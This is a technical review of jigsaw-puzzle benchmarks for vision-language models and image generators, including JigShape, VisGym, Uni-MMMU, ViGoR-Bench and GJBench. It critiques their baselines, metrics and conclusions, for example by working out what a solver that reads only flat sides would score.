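Li and colleagues wrote a search program that uses only tabs, blanks and flat sides. It solved all 500 test puzzles of each size, and they take this to confirm that every puzzle has a unique solution. But a search that stops at the first arrangement that fits doesn't show whether there are others. Shapes do reduce the ambiguity a lot, since two interior pieces of plain sky are interchangeable about one time in 16, whereas two square tiles of plain sky always are. A solver has to use the picture to resolve the remaining cases.

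### A score for shapes

Besides the usual three scores, Li and colleagues measure shape compatibility, the share of inner seams in the model's answer where a tab meets a blank. Random guessing scores below 50%, because it puts many flat sides inside the puzzle, where they can't fit anything.

A 4×4 puzzle has 16 × 15 = 240 ways to put one piece directly to the left of another. In 136 of them, neither facing side is flat. Twelve of these are original neighbours, which always fit, and the other 124 fit half the time, so the chance level is (12 + 62)/240 = 30.8%. It rises to 39.0% on 8×8, 42.3% on 12×12 and 44.1% on 16×16, because larger puzzles have a smaller share of flat sides.

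The score treats each seam separately. Lin and Wang use a stricter score for puzzle pieces drawn by image generators. The pieces have to interlock in a single arrangement.

### One model well above chance

Li and colleagues tested five commercial and open models zero-shot on 250 puzzles per grid size, running one model both with and without reasoning. They also fine-tuned two smaller open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, on 6,500 puzzles of mixed sizes. They skipped the 16×16 grid for the zero-shot models, which already scored at chance on 12×12.

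| Model | 4×4, exact match | 4×4, pieces | 8×8, pieces | 12×12, pieces | 16×16, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.40% | 69.65% | 4.37% | 0.67% | – |
| Grok-4.2, reasoning | 0% | 11.97% | 1.66% | 0.67% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 8.50% | 1.38% | 0.38% | – |
| Grok-4.2, no reasoning | 0% | 6.90% | 1.54% | 0.64% | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 6.75% | 1.57% | 0.52% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 6.62% | 1.57% | 0.69% | – |
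| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 90.80% | 97.28% | 27.34% | 3.44% | 0.40% |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 89.20% | 97.82% | 33.58% | 4.57% | 0.35% |
| Chance | 0% | 6.25% | 1.56% | 0.69% | 0.39% |

They conclude that only GPT-5.5 beats guessing, which is slightly too strict. Guessing on 250 puzzles of 16 pieces would score within about a point of 6.25%, and Grok-4.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.8 both score above that range. The improvement is small, though, since Grok places about two of 16 pieces correctly and guessing places one on average.

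All the models that do well on 4×4 grids do badly on larger ones. Li and colleagues call this a scaling cliff and contrast it with classical programs that handle thousands of pieces.

### What the flat sides give away

Chance is the wrong thing to compare these scores with. The pieces are upright, so a piece with a flat top and a flat left side can only be the top-left corner. A piece with just a flat top belongs somewhere in the top row. A solver that reads the flat sides and ignores everything else, including the tabs and the picture, can place all four corners with certainty. On a 4×4 puzzle it then has two pieces to order on each of the four sides and four to order in the middle, which leaves

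2⁴ × 4! = 384

arrangements out of about 2 × 10¹³.

Li and colleagues don't report how such a solver would score, but guessing the order within any group of pieces gets one of them right on average. The solver would therefore get four pieces right in the corners, one on each of the four sides, and one in the middle, for an average of nine on any grid.

Adjacency accuracy in a 4×4 puzzle is the share of its 24 pairs of neighbours that stay adjacent. Four pairs consist of the two middle pieces of a side, which stay adjacent in either order. Eight pairs join a corner to a border piece, and half of these stay adjacent. Eight join a border piece to an interior piece, and a quarter stay adjacent. The other four lie within the middle block, and two thirds stay adjacent. The average total is 4 + 4 + 2 + 8/3 = 12.7 pairs, or 53%. The same kind of counting gives the other figures.

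| Flat sides only (calculated, not from the JigShape paper) | Pieces | Neighbours | Shape compatibility | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 56.3% | 52.8% | 68.1% | 0.26% |
| 8×8 | 14.1% | 12.8% | 53.0% | practically 0 |
| 12×12 | 6.3% | 5.7% | 51.2% | practically 0 |
| 16×16 | 3.5% | 3.2% | 50.7% | practically 0 |

GPT-5.5 looks less impressive on 4×4 against this baseline. It places 11 pieces, compared with nine from flat sides alone. Its adjacency accuracy of 54.2% is about a point above the baseline, and its shape compatibility of 71.3% is three points above. Li and colleagues cite both percentages as signs that the model uses the picture and the shapes, but on their own they are little evidence that it does more than look for flat sides.

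GPT-5.5 solved 66 of the 250 puzzles completely, while a solver that uses only the flat sides would solve about one in 384. So the model must be getting information from the tabs, the picture or both, at least some of the time.

On the 184 puzzles GPT-5.5 failed, 58.8% of pieces were correct, 37.8% of neighbours were preserved and 61.1% of seams were compatible. These figures come from removing the solved puzzles, which score 100% on every measure, from the averages. The share of correct pieces is close to the flat-side level, but the other two shares are well below theirs. A 4×4 arrangement that respects every flat side always has at least as many preserved neighbour pairs as correct pieces. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.4 correct pieces and 9.1 preserved pairs on the failed puzzles, so some of its answers must put flat sides inside the puzzle or two pieces in one cell.

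On 8×8 it places only 2.8 pieces, fewer than the four corners, even though Li and colleagues explain in the prompt that corner pieces have two flat sides and ask the model to find them first. The other zero-shot models already fail to do this on 4×4. I suspect much of what the benchmark measures in these models is whether they can see a flat side and keep track of which numbered piece has it, skills that come before any geometric reasoning.

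### Corners, borders and interiors

Li and colleagues break down the fine-tuned models' scores by type of piece. Again, they do not calculate the figures in the column for flat sides.

| Grid | Kind of piece | Flat sides only | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | Corner | 100% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| 4×4 | Border | 50% | 97.0% | 97.9% |
| 4×4 | Interior | 25% | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| 8×8 | Corner | 100% | 66.6% | 78.8% |
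| 8×8 | Border | 16.7% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| 8×8 | Interior | 2.8% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| 12×12 | Corner | 100% | 34.2% | 39.7% |
| 12×12 | Border | 10% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 12×12 | Interior | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

They read the pattern as a sign that the models mostly rely on flat sides. I don't think that fits the 8×8 rows. The models lose points there on the corners, which flat sides fully determine, and gain points in the interior, where the lack of flat sides shows only that a piece isn't on the border. The models seem to use flat sides, tabs and picture content, all unreliably.

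On 8×8 puzzles, Gemma preserves 38.4% of the neighbours, but a tab meets a blank at 87.1% of its seams. Even if all the preserved neighbours are joined correctly, at least 79% of the remaining seams must also pair a tab with a blank, where chance would give about half. Gemma has learned that tabs go into blanks, but it joins many pieces this way that don't belong together.

On 12×12 both models fall below the flat-side baseline overall, with 3.4% and 4.6% of pieces against 6.3%. On 16×16 they are at chance.

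### Cutting off the tabs

To find out how much the models depend on shape, Li and colleagues cut 4×4 puzzles a second time with straight sides.

| Model | Pieces, tabs | Pieces, straight | Neighbours, tabs | Neighbours, straight | Exact, tabs | Exact, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.65% | 23.90% | 54.22% | 25.69% | 26.40% | 0.40% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 97.28% | 10.00% | 95.77% | 30.97% | 90.80% | 0% |
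| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 97.82% | 13.78% | 97.35% | 35.48% | 89.20% | 0% |
| Chance | 6.25% | 6.25% | 20.00% | 20.00% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 uses the geometry of tabs and blanks, and that the fine-tuned models rely on geometry and mostly ignore the picture.

A straight cut removes at least three cues at once. It removes the fit between tab and blank, which is the cue Li and colleagues have in mind. It makes every side of every piece flat, so flat sides no longer mark the border. It also removes the strip of the neighbour's picture that each tab carries, which is a very good seam cue. A solver that uses flat sides drops from 56% to 6% when it loses the border cue alone, a larger drop than GPT-5.5's 46 points. Li and colleagues also changed the prompt to instruct the model to rely only on the picture. The experiment shows that GPT-5.5 was using something the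 straight cut removed, but not that it was matching tabs to blanks. Straight pieces with a line drawn along the border of the puzzle would have separated the first two cues, and tabs filled with plain grey would have isolated the third.

The fine-tuned models had trained only on pieces with tabs, so their collapse on straight pieces may just mean that those pieces were unfamiliar. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune a version on straight pieces as a control. Zhang and colleagues' models of similar size learned to solve 75% to 81% of 3×3 puzzles with square tiles, so models of about this size can learn to solve puzzles from the picture.

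The fine-tuned models' exact-match scores are also direct evidence that they use the picture when the pieces have tabs. A solver that used shapes perfectly but ignored the picture would have to guess between interchangeable pieces. The two middle pieces on each side are interchangeable one time in eight, and the solver would then order them wrongly half the time. Its exact match would be at most (15/16)⁴, or 77%, and any interchangeable pieces in the interior would lower it further. The two models reached 91% and 89%. Without tabs, they put few pieces in the right cell but keep more neighbours together than chance, 31% and 35% against 20%.

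The straight-cut and tabbed scores may come from different sets of photographs. Li and colleagues describe 500 straight-cut puzzles made from the same photographs as the 500 tabbed puzzles in the test set. But their scores for tabbed pieces are identical to those in their main results, which come from the 250 evaluation puzzles, and they say they are holding back the test set for a competition. A different sample of photographs could plausibly move a score by a few points, which would matter little here because the drops are 46 to 87 points.

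### Why larger grids are harder

Li and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in performance on larger grids to the architecture of current models, which they think can't keep many constraints consistent at once. Several more mundane explanations are possible, and some are easy to check.

One is image resolution. The combined image of the pieces grows with the grid, from 724×744 pixels on 4×4 to 3,292×3,312 on 16×16, so each piece stays roughly 180 to 205 pixels wide. That helps only if the model receives the image at full size. According to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, the "high" detail setting on GPT-5.6 shrinks a large image to 2,500 patches, or about 1,600 pixels on each side. The 8×8 layout would fit within that limit, but the 12×12 layout would lose about a third of its width and height. The "original" setting would preserve it. OpenAI's rules vary by model and setting,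 and Li and colleagues don't report which setting they used for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic has two image-size tiers for Claude models. The 8×8 layout fits in the higher tier, but the lower one would shrink it by almost a third. The 4×4 layout fits in both, so shrinking can't explain why Claude Opus 4.8 fails on it. If GPT-5.5 follows similar rules to GPT-5.6, shrinking is unlikely to explain its drop in performance between 4×4 and 8×8, but it could contribute on larger grids.

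The length of the answer is another possible explanation. A 16×16 answer has 256 entries, or a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that models write in), which is not long by current standards. But some answers do seem to have been incomplete or unusable. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.38% on 12×12, well below the 0.69% expected from guessing, and leaving pieces out is the easiest way to do worse than guessing. The fine-tuned models have an adjacency accuracy of 0.00% on 16×16, where random arrangements would preserve about 7 of the 480 neighbour pairs per puzzle. Either their answers were not valid arrangements or something went wrong in the scoring.

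Larger grids also make search harder. A 4×4 puzzle has 480 possible seams between two pieces, an 8×8 puzzle has 8,064 and a 12×12 puzzle has 41,184. A program can check them all, but a model that compares pieces one by one in its reasoning can check only a small fraction.

Another of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests that search isn't the main problem. They gave the models the correct cells of some of the pieces in an 8×8 puzzle and scored only the rest. In the version with the most help, the models were given 60 of the 64 cells and had to place the last four pieces. That leaves 24 arrangements, the same number as in a 2×2 puzzle, and every missing piece touches pieces whose positions are given. The fine-tuned Qwen model got 25.0% of the pieces right, the same as guessing among four cells. Li and colleagues put GPT-5.5's score at 25% in their discussion and at 2.5% in their table, and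 neither is better than guessing. They report that the model put the four pieces into the right 2×2 block but in the wrong order.

The models still couldn't tell which of four pieces belonged in which cell, even with almost no search left to do. The remaining difficulty was finding the four numbered pieces and their neighbours in a picture of 64 pieces and comparing their edges. This looks to me more like a failure of perception, or of connecting a number in the text to a place in the image, than a failure to manage constraints.

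Smaller hints also gave little or no help. Given the whole border, the Qwen model correctly placed 18.8% of the interior pieces, compared with 16.4% without the hint. A text hint that grouped pieces by colour lowered its piece accuracy from 27.3% to 18.5%. The model had not been trained on prompts with hints, so the unfamiliar format may partly explain both results.

### How far training explains the cliff

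Li and colleagues base their argument for an architectural limit mainly on a second fine-tuning run. They trained the Qwen model on 20,000 puzzles and gave more weight to the larger grids. The model got worse on every grid, and they infer that no distribution of training data would help.

That doesn't follow, because the model also fell from 97.3% to 56.4% on 4×4 puzzles, which it could clearly learn. Something about the run was bad for learning in general. Reading only flat sides gives 56.3%, almost the same as the model's score. The model's shape compatibility was also close, at 67.9% against 68.1% for flat sides, and it solved two of the 250 puzzles. Only adjacency accuracy differs, at 31.7% against 52.8%, which could happen if the model often put two pieces in the same cell. The match may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect from a model that had learned only the flat-side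 shortcut.

The original run was also very short, with one pass through 6,500 puzzles in batches of 64, or about 100 weight updates. Only 1,000 of those puzzles were 12×12 and 500 were 16×16, although Li and colleagues had almost 23,000 training puzzles of each size. A run this short can't establish what an architecture is unable to learn.

### The same fall on other puzzles

Accuracy also drops with size in puzzles without tabs or dense layouts. In the *LLM Jigsaw Puzzle Benchmark*, models see the finished picture and put its square tiles back by swapping them over many turns. GPT-5.2 solved 95% of the 3×3 puzzles, 40% of the 4×4 and none of the 5×5. Gemini 3 Pro solved 85%, 25% and 10%. The benchmark used only 20 hand-picked pictures, so each one counts for five percentage points, but the trend is clear. On 5×5 both models still placed nearly half the tiles correctly, so they didn't fall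 to chance as the JigShape models do. Having the finished picture must help, because a model can then place each tile without comparing it with any other.

Real cardboard puzzles give a separate check on perception. For *PuzzleMate*, part of a project on assistants in smart glasses, Dasgupta, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) photographed three 48-piece puzzles from the solver's viewpoint. They asked models whether a given piece, already the right way up, fits a given gap. GPT-5.2 was right 69% of the time with a good camera and 66% with the glasses' camera, compared with 50% for guessing. When choosing among five numbered pieces for one gap, it was right 56% and 50% of the time, respectively, compared with 20% for guessing.

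These questions involve one gap and at most five pieces, so they require little search. After correction for guessing, GPT-5.2's accuracy was below 50%. A model with that error rate on single pieces would make many mistakes on a 64-piece puzzle even if it searched perfectly. The better camera reduced errors on both tasks, so some of them come from the images, but most remained.

### Newer models

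The models JigShape tested are no longer the strongest. *PainterBench* (2026) lists release dates of April 2025 for Llama 4 Maverick, June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out two months after JigShape. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published JigShape scores for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, any Claude Fable 5 model or Gemini 4.

Scores on other puzzles are a poor substitute for a direct test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles, but these don't require comparing the edges of photographs. GPT-5.5 was already far ahead of the other zero-shot models on 4×4, so I expect newer models to do better there, and I'm much less sure about 8×8. The closest thing to a direct test is Wang and colleagues' trial of GPT-6 Astra on eroded museum pictures. The model almost never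 solved a 5×5 puzzle, though those pieces have worn edges instead of tabs.

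## 2025 to 2026: solving by acting and by drawing

In the tests that Li and colleagues ran, a model saw the pieces once and wrote down where each one belonged. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 let models work more like a person, who tries a piece, looks at the result and tries again. Others ask image generators to draw the finished picture or even the pieces themselves. Both formats change what a score measures. A model that can look at every attempt doesn't have to assemble the picture internally, and a model that must draw its answer can fail because it draws badly.

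### Moving the pieces

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 17 tasks that a model solves step by step, including a jigsaw with square tiles. At each step the model sees the current arrangement and replies with one action. It can swap two tiles, reorder all the tiles, or stop. It then receives the new picture, a short message such as "executed" or "invalid format", and the number of steps left. When the model stops, a program checks the arrangement and awards 1 or 0. The easy version is a 2×2 puzzle with a limit of 20 steps, and the hard version is a 3×3 puzzle with a limit of 30.

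These limits are generous. A single reordering can solve any puzzle, and a model that only swaps tiles needs at most eight swaps on a 3×3, because each swap can put at least one tile in its correct cell and the last swap places two. Even so, the average success of the 12 models fell to near zero when the puzzle grew from 2×2 to 3×3. Among the 17 tasks, only counting objects had a comparable drop.

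The format makes the 2×2 puzzle easier because a model can often solve it by trial and error. If the starting order is wrong, 23 others remain, and with 20 steps a model can try 19 of them and still have a step left to stop. A model that could only tell a finished picture from a scrambled one would therefore solve 19 of 23 puzzles, or 83%, without comparing any edges. The same method almost never works on a 3×3, where 29 attempts cover less than one in 12,000 of the possible orders. This difference may explain some of the drop between the two sizes.

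The models apparently made poor use of trial and error anyway. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the failures in the logs of all their tasks, and in more than 60% of the logs the tested model kept repeating an action without progress. In one 2×2 jigsaw, GPT-5 swapped the top two tiles at each of the first six steps, so the puzzle alternated between two arrangements and ended up back where it started. Other common failures were stopping too early and ignoring earlier feedback.

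They also count it as a failure when a model solves jigsaws by swapping instead of reordering. That seems too harsh, since swaps are enough to solve the puzzle and let the model check its work after each move. The mistake in the GPT-5 example was that the model did not change its plan when the same picture returned.

VisGym also has a puzzle like a jigsaw without a picture, in which the model fits five or six flat shapes into a grid. The average success rate was about 1%. To separate seeing from planning, Wang and colleagues redrew this puzzle and three other tasks in text characters, so that a model could solve them without processing an image. GPT-5 did much better on most of the four text versions, often scoring three or four times as high, so its main difficulty on those tasks was reading the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one, got worse on another and barely changed on the other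 two. A photograph has no such text version, so nobody can run this comparison on an ordinary jigsaw.

The strongest model in VisGym, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from 2025. Newer models probably do better on the 2×2 jigsaw, where search could help most.

### What the feedback gives away

Wang and colleagues also showed the models the finished picture at the start of five tasks, including the jigsaw, and success rose substantially overall. They conclude that a major bottleneck is constructing or imagining the goal. For the jigsaw, a simpler explanation is that a model with the finished picture no longer has to compare the tiles with each other.

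On two of the five tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse when they could see the goal, often because they stopped before reaching it. Wang and colleagues then showed Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 pairs of starting and finished pictures from each task and asked whether the two looked exactly the same. It wrongly answered yes for 80% of the pairs in one of those two tasks and 57% in the other, but for only 2% of the jigsaw pairs. So the model can tell a scrambled photograph from the original, but it's less clear that it could spot one misplaced pair of similar tiles, as it must near the end of a 3×3 puzzle.

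The *LLM Jigsaw Puzzle Benchmark* also supplies the finished picture. According to its *Benchmark Results* page, it gives the models their last three moves and the number of tiles currently correct as well.

That count of correctly placed tiles is enough to solve the puzzle without looking at the image. If tile A is in the wrong cell, the tile now in A's correct cell must also be misplaced, so swapping the two raises the count by at least one. A program could therefore try swaps, keep those that raise the count and undo the rest. A 3×3 puzzle has only 36 possible swaps and a 5×5 has 300, so given enough turns this always works.

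The models don't seem to have searched this systematically, because GPT-5.2 solved none of the 5×5 puzzles even with the count. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same extra information but solved only 20% of the 3×3 puzzles and placed 47.2% of the tiles correctly, although it ran at high reasoning effort and the other two models at low. GPT-5.2 solved 95%, and that gap is far too large to be chance, even with only 20 pictures.

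In VisGym the messages show only whether an action was valid, so a model has to judge its progress from the picture. A VisGym score is therefore better evidence about perception than a score from a benchmark that reports the number of correct tiles to the model.

### Tools and code

Some systems give the model tools for handling the image. *AdaReasoner* includes tools that paste a candidate piece into the gap. The model can then judge whether the joined picture looks broken instead of comparing two separate images. When Janjua and colleagues tried pasting on BLINK, it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but hurt GPT-5 Mini.

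A code interpreter goes further because the model can write a program to compare the tiles. If the tiles are clean and square, the model only needs to reproduce one of the solvers from the 2010s, which would score all 2,520 possible seams of a 6×6 puzzle almost instantly. The test then measures programming and image processing, and a model could pass it without being able to assemble a picture mentally.

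Current agents can still fail at the puzzle. The benchmark *AgentVista* includes a 6×6 puzzle on which a model with a code interpreter failed to cut out the pieces correctly. Every later step depends on these cuts. If one is a few pixels off, the strip along a tile's edge contains background or part of another tile, which makes the seam scores meaningless. Research solvers avoid this problem because they receive each tile as a separate, exactly cropped image.

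The failure shows that an agent can lack a basic skill that every later step depends on, locating boundaries in an image to the pixel. It is weak evidence about spatial reasoning in the usual sense. Training can improve how models act on puzzles, as Zeng and colleagues found with their code-writing model, but a trained agent's score still depends on a combination of perception, search and tool use.

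### Drawing both answers before choosing

*Uni-MMMU* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that can both read and draw images benefit from trying both pieces, as people often do when they can't decide between two. Its jigsaw question has almost the same design as BLINK's, with three tiles, a hole and two candidates from the same picture.

The model must first draw the picture with one candidate in place, then draw it with the other, and then choose with both drawings in view. The benchmark grades the drawings and the choice separately. It compares each drawing with a correctly pasted version using DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. The drawing score is 1 minus the average difference, with a penalty if the model doesn't produce exactly two images. The choice is marked right or wrong, and random guessing averages 50%.

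| Model | Drawings | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with GPT-image | 80.7 | 80.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 72.0 | 43.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 70.3 | 48.0% |
| Ovis-U1 | 57.0 | 53.0% |
| Bagel | 56.0 | 48.0% |
| Nano Banana | 48.9 | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1, no drawings | – | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, no drawings | – | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no drawings | – | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1, correct drawings supplied | – | 98.0% |

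Only the combination of GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's image generator chose clearly better than chance. Zou and colleagues infer from the table that better drawings go with better choices. The top row fits that pattern, but among the other five models, better drawings go with worse choices. Nano Banana, Google's image generator, has the worst drawings and the best choices of the five.

The drawing score is also hard to interpret, because three of the four tiles are already in the picture and a model can get most of the credit by copying them. OmniGen2 scored 70.3 even though it copied the incomplete picture every time and never filled the hole. Nano Banana lost points because it drew the wrong number of images 13.3% of the time and irrelevant images 41.6% of the time.

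The last row is the most informative. GPT-4.1 scored 2 points higher when it drew its own completions, which is too little to mean much, but it chose correctly 98% of the time when the researchers supplied correctly pasted pictures. So it can recognize the coherent picture when someone else completes it. An image generator redraws the scene instead of pasting in the tile, so it can blend a wrong tile into its surroundings and hide the break that would have shown the tile was wrong. Zou and colleagues report that drifting backgrounds and styles were common failures in their other tasks.

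GPT-4.1 does surprisingly well here, given that pasted candidates made GPT-5 Mini worse on BLINK. The two studies used different pictures, models and prompts, and either one alone would give a misleading idea of how much pasting helps.

### Drawing the solution

*ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an image or video generator a scrambled picture and requires it to produce the restored one, instead of answering a multiple-choice question. A program scrambles the pictures at several grid sizes, so a correct original always exists. The jigsaw is one of the benchmark's 20 kinds of task, which total 918 items.

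Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the generated picture, given the input, the instruction and the original picture. It gives a pass or a fail on each of four criteria. The generator must keep the parts of the input that shouldn't change, follow the instructions, produce a clean image, and reach the right solution. For videos and for models that draw intermediate steps, Gemini also rates the process from 0 to 100.

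Success on jigsaws and mazes fell sharply and steadily as the grid grew. Sudoku results were best on medium grids, which Han and colleagues suspect reflects how often each size appears in the training data. Jigsaws were among the rule-based tasks on which even the leading models scored lowest, far below written algebra and block building.

Only the last of the four criteria measures whether a model solved the puzzle, so averaging all four can overrate a generator that makes clean pictures. FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, for example, averages 38.9 over the whole benchmark but reaches the right solution 1.6% of the time. The criterion about preserving the input also suits jigsaws poorly, because nearly every part of a scrambled picture has to move.

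The judge is another weak point. Han and colleagues compared it with three human experts on 1,080 final pictures, and it agreed with them on 78.6% of pass-or-fail decisions when it could see a reference answer and 70.5% when it could not. Most of the generators they tested reach the right solution less than 5% of the time across the benchmark. If the judge wrongly passed one failure in twenty, a generator that never solved anything would score as well as these. Large differences, such as Nano Banana Pro's 46.4% against 13.4% for GPT-image-1, are too big for such errors to explain. Jigsaws don't seem to need a judge, since a program could compare the output directly with the original.

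Splitting the work into steps did not reliably help. When an external language model planned the edits, GPT-image-1's score rose from 13.4% to 19.7%, but Nano Banana Pro's fell from 46.4% to 40.2%. Each step redraws the picture, so small errors accumulate.

These limitations may not be permanent. Han and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit on 10,000 8×8 mazes, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, and raised its success rate on smaller mazes from 2% to 97%. They did not train it this way on jigsaws, which also require the model to keep the content of every tile intact while moving it.

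### Drawing the pieces

Image generators are strongest at making neighbouring areas of a picture agree, which they can do without modelling the whole scene. This helps them draw a restored jigsaw, where neighbouring parts of the scene are next to each other again. Lin and Wang designed GJBench, published in November 2026, to remove this advantage by asking for a picture of the loose pieces instead.

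The prompt describes a scene, such as a forested island in a crater lake, and specifies 4, 9 or 16 interlocking pieces scattered over a plain background without touching. The pieces must come from a square grid, with one tab and one matching socket on each shared side. Each piece is rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees, and the assembled pieces must form one continuous scene. If a bridge crosses two pieces, its halves may end up at opposite ends of the canvas, so the generator can't use neighbouring pixels to make them match.

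Some prompts also include a photograph of the scene (the reference), an image of empty piece outlines in their final positions (the layout), or both. The 32 scenes, four input combinations, three piece counts and five generators give 1,920 pictures.

As a control, each generator also draws every scene as one ordinary picture, which a program cuts into exact pieces. These pieces meet every requirement by construction. If they score well and the pieces the generator draws itself score badly, the generator can draw the scene but not divide it into pieces.

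### Three separate scores

A program without any learned components does all the grading. Lin and Wang had tested two open vision-language models as judges in a small pilot and found them useless. The models saw pairs of puzzles, one exact and one with a piece replaced by a copy of another. None of the eight set-ups got more than one of its four pairs right, and six rejected every puzzle, including the exact ones. Both were Gemma 4 models, with up to 31 billion weights, so the result doesn't directly show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a poor judge, but it is a reason for caution.

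The scatter score is the share of pictures with exactly the requested number of pieces. The program finds the background colour, removes the background and counts the connected regions that are left, so two pieces that touch count as one.

The interlock score asks whether the outlines fit together, ignoring the picture. The program looks for the arrangement in which tabs fill sockets best and computes

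interlock = 2 × (tab pixels that lie inside sockets) ÷ (all tab pixels + all socket pixels).

In a 2×2 puzzle where every tab and every socket covers 100 pixels, there are four inner seams, so a perfect puzzle scores 2 × 400 ÷ 800 = 1. If one piece is missing, two seams remain, but the other three pieces still have six tabs and sockets in total, so the score is 2 × 200 ÷ 600 = 0.67. In practice, an exact cut scores 0.95 and one with a missing piece scores 0.63, because pixels never line up perfectly.

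The score requires all the pieces to fit in a single arrangement. Otherwise, if a generator drew a tab too far to one side, the tab could count as a match for a socket on some other piece that was shifted the same way. Nine pieces that can each be turned four ways have about 95 billion arrangements, so the program uses an optimisation method that finds the best one without trying them all. With 16 pieces it sometimes runs out of time, but this lowers a generator's average score by at most 0.03.

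The reconstruction score applies only when the prompt includes a reference. The program compares every piece with every cell of the photograph, in all four turns, and pairs them up as well as possible. The similarity s of a piece and its cell is high when light, contrast and local patterns agree at several scales. With N pieces requested and k drawn,

reconstruction = 2 × Σs ÷ (N + k),

so both missing and surplus pieces lower the score.

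### What the generators drew

Each cell of the table gives the averages for 4, 9 and 16 pieces. The lower rows come from pictures that a program made.

| | Right number of pieces | Interlock | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.6 | 98 / 98 / 94% | 0.74 / 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.45 / 0.49 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 95 / 83 / 45% | 0.63 / 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.45 / 0.48 |
| Muse Image 1.0 | 74 / 72 / 50% | 0.56 / 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.44 |
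| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 79 / 76 / 65% | 0.51 / 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.37 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 73 / 67 / 39% | 0.28 / 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.35 / 0.39 |
| Control: own whole picture, cut | 100 / 100 / 100% | 0.95 / 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Exact cut, tabs shifted sideways | – | 0.48 / 0.78 / 0.77 | – |
| Exact cut of a different scene | – | 0.95 / 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.43 / 0.48 |

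GPT Image 2.6 almost always draws the right number of pieces. The other generators miscount more often as the number of pieces rises. Nano Banana 2.1 adds pieces, while Qwen-Image-2.1 merges neighbouring ones.

Its interlock score of about 0.74 means that its tabs and sockets mostly correspond but don't fit. At roughly nine in ten seams, a tab meets a socket of about the same size, which is the kind of match JigShape's shape compatibility rewards. But at 9 and 16 pieces, fewer than half of its pictures score as high as an exact cut with the tabs shifted sideways by a tenth of a cell, and even those shifted pieces wouldn't fit together cleanly.

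Reconstruction is much worse than the numbers suggest at first sight. Two unrelated photographs still have some local similarity, so pieces from an entirely different scene score 0.35 to 0.48. On the scale from a different scene to an exact cut, GPT Image 2.6 gets only 2% to 5% of the way. Its rise from 0.38 to 0.49 is no improvement either, since the score for a different scene rises just as much. (Lin and Wang calculated these comparison scores on eight of the 32 scenes, so small differences mean little.)

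Scoring outline and content separately could hide cases where a piece's outline matches one cell and its content matches another. Lin and Wang checked for this by requiring a single arrangement to satisfy both. The reconstruction scores fell by only a few hundredths, because there was little correct content to misplace.

### Copying outlines without placing content

Showing the outlines helped four of the five generators. Qwen-Image-2.1 gained 0.48 on interlock, and GPT Image 2.6 gained 0.14. So these generators can copy outlines that fit but rarely create them on their own.

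Showing the photograph made three of the generators worse at counting or interlocking and none measurably better. Qwen-Image-2.1 drew the right number of pieces 21 percentage points less often with the photograph than without it.

The outlines did not reliably help FLUX 3 Image Klein, probably because its image generator often received altered instructions, a problem that has little to do with spatial reasoning. A language model first rewrites the prompt and input images as a caption, and the generator receives only that caption. When the prompt included outlines but no photograph, 45% of the captions described pieces in neat rows or a grid, which no prompt had asked for, and only 31% kept the instruction to turn the pieces.

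### Square tiles that stay in place

The difficulty might come entirely from drawing tabs, so Lin and Wang repeated the nine-piece test with square tiles. In the simplest version, the generator receives the photograph and must return it as nine upright tiles in their original places, separated by narrow strips of background. For comparison, the same generator redraws the whole photograph, and a program then cuts it into tiles.

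| Reconstruction, nine upright tiles | Tiles drawn by the generator | Redrawn whole, cut by a program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.6 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Muse Image 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Exact cut of the photograph | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Exact cut of a different scene | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The generators do badly on this test even though nothing has to move. On a scale from a different scene to an exact cut, the best of them, Nano Banana 2.1, scores about a third, and Qwen-Image-2.1 scores about zero. Most of them reproduce the photograph quite well when they don't have to divide it. Lin and Wang conclude that the hard part is giving each piece its own region of the picture.

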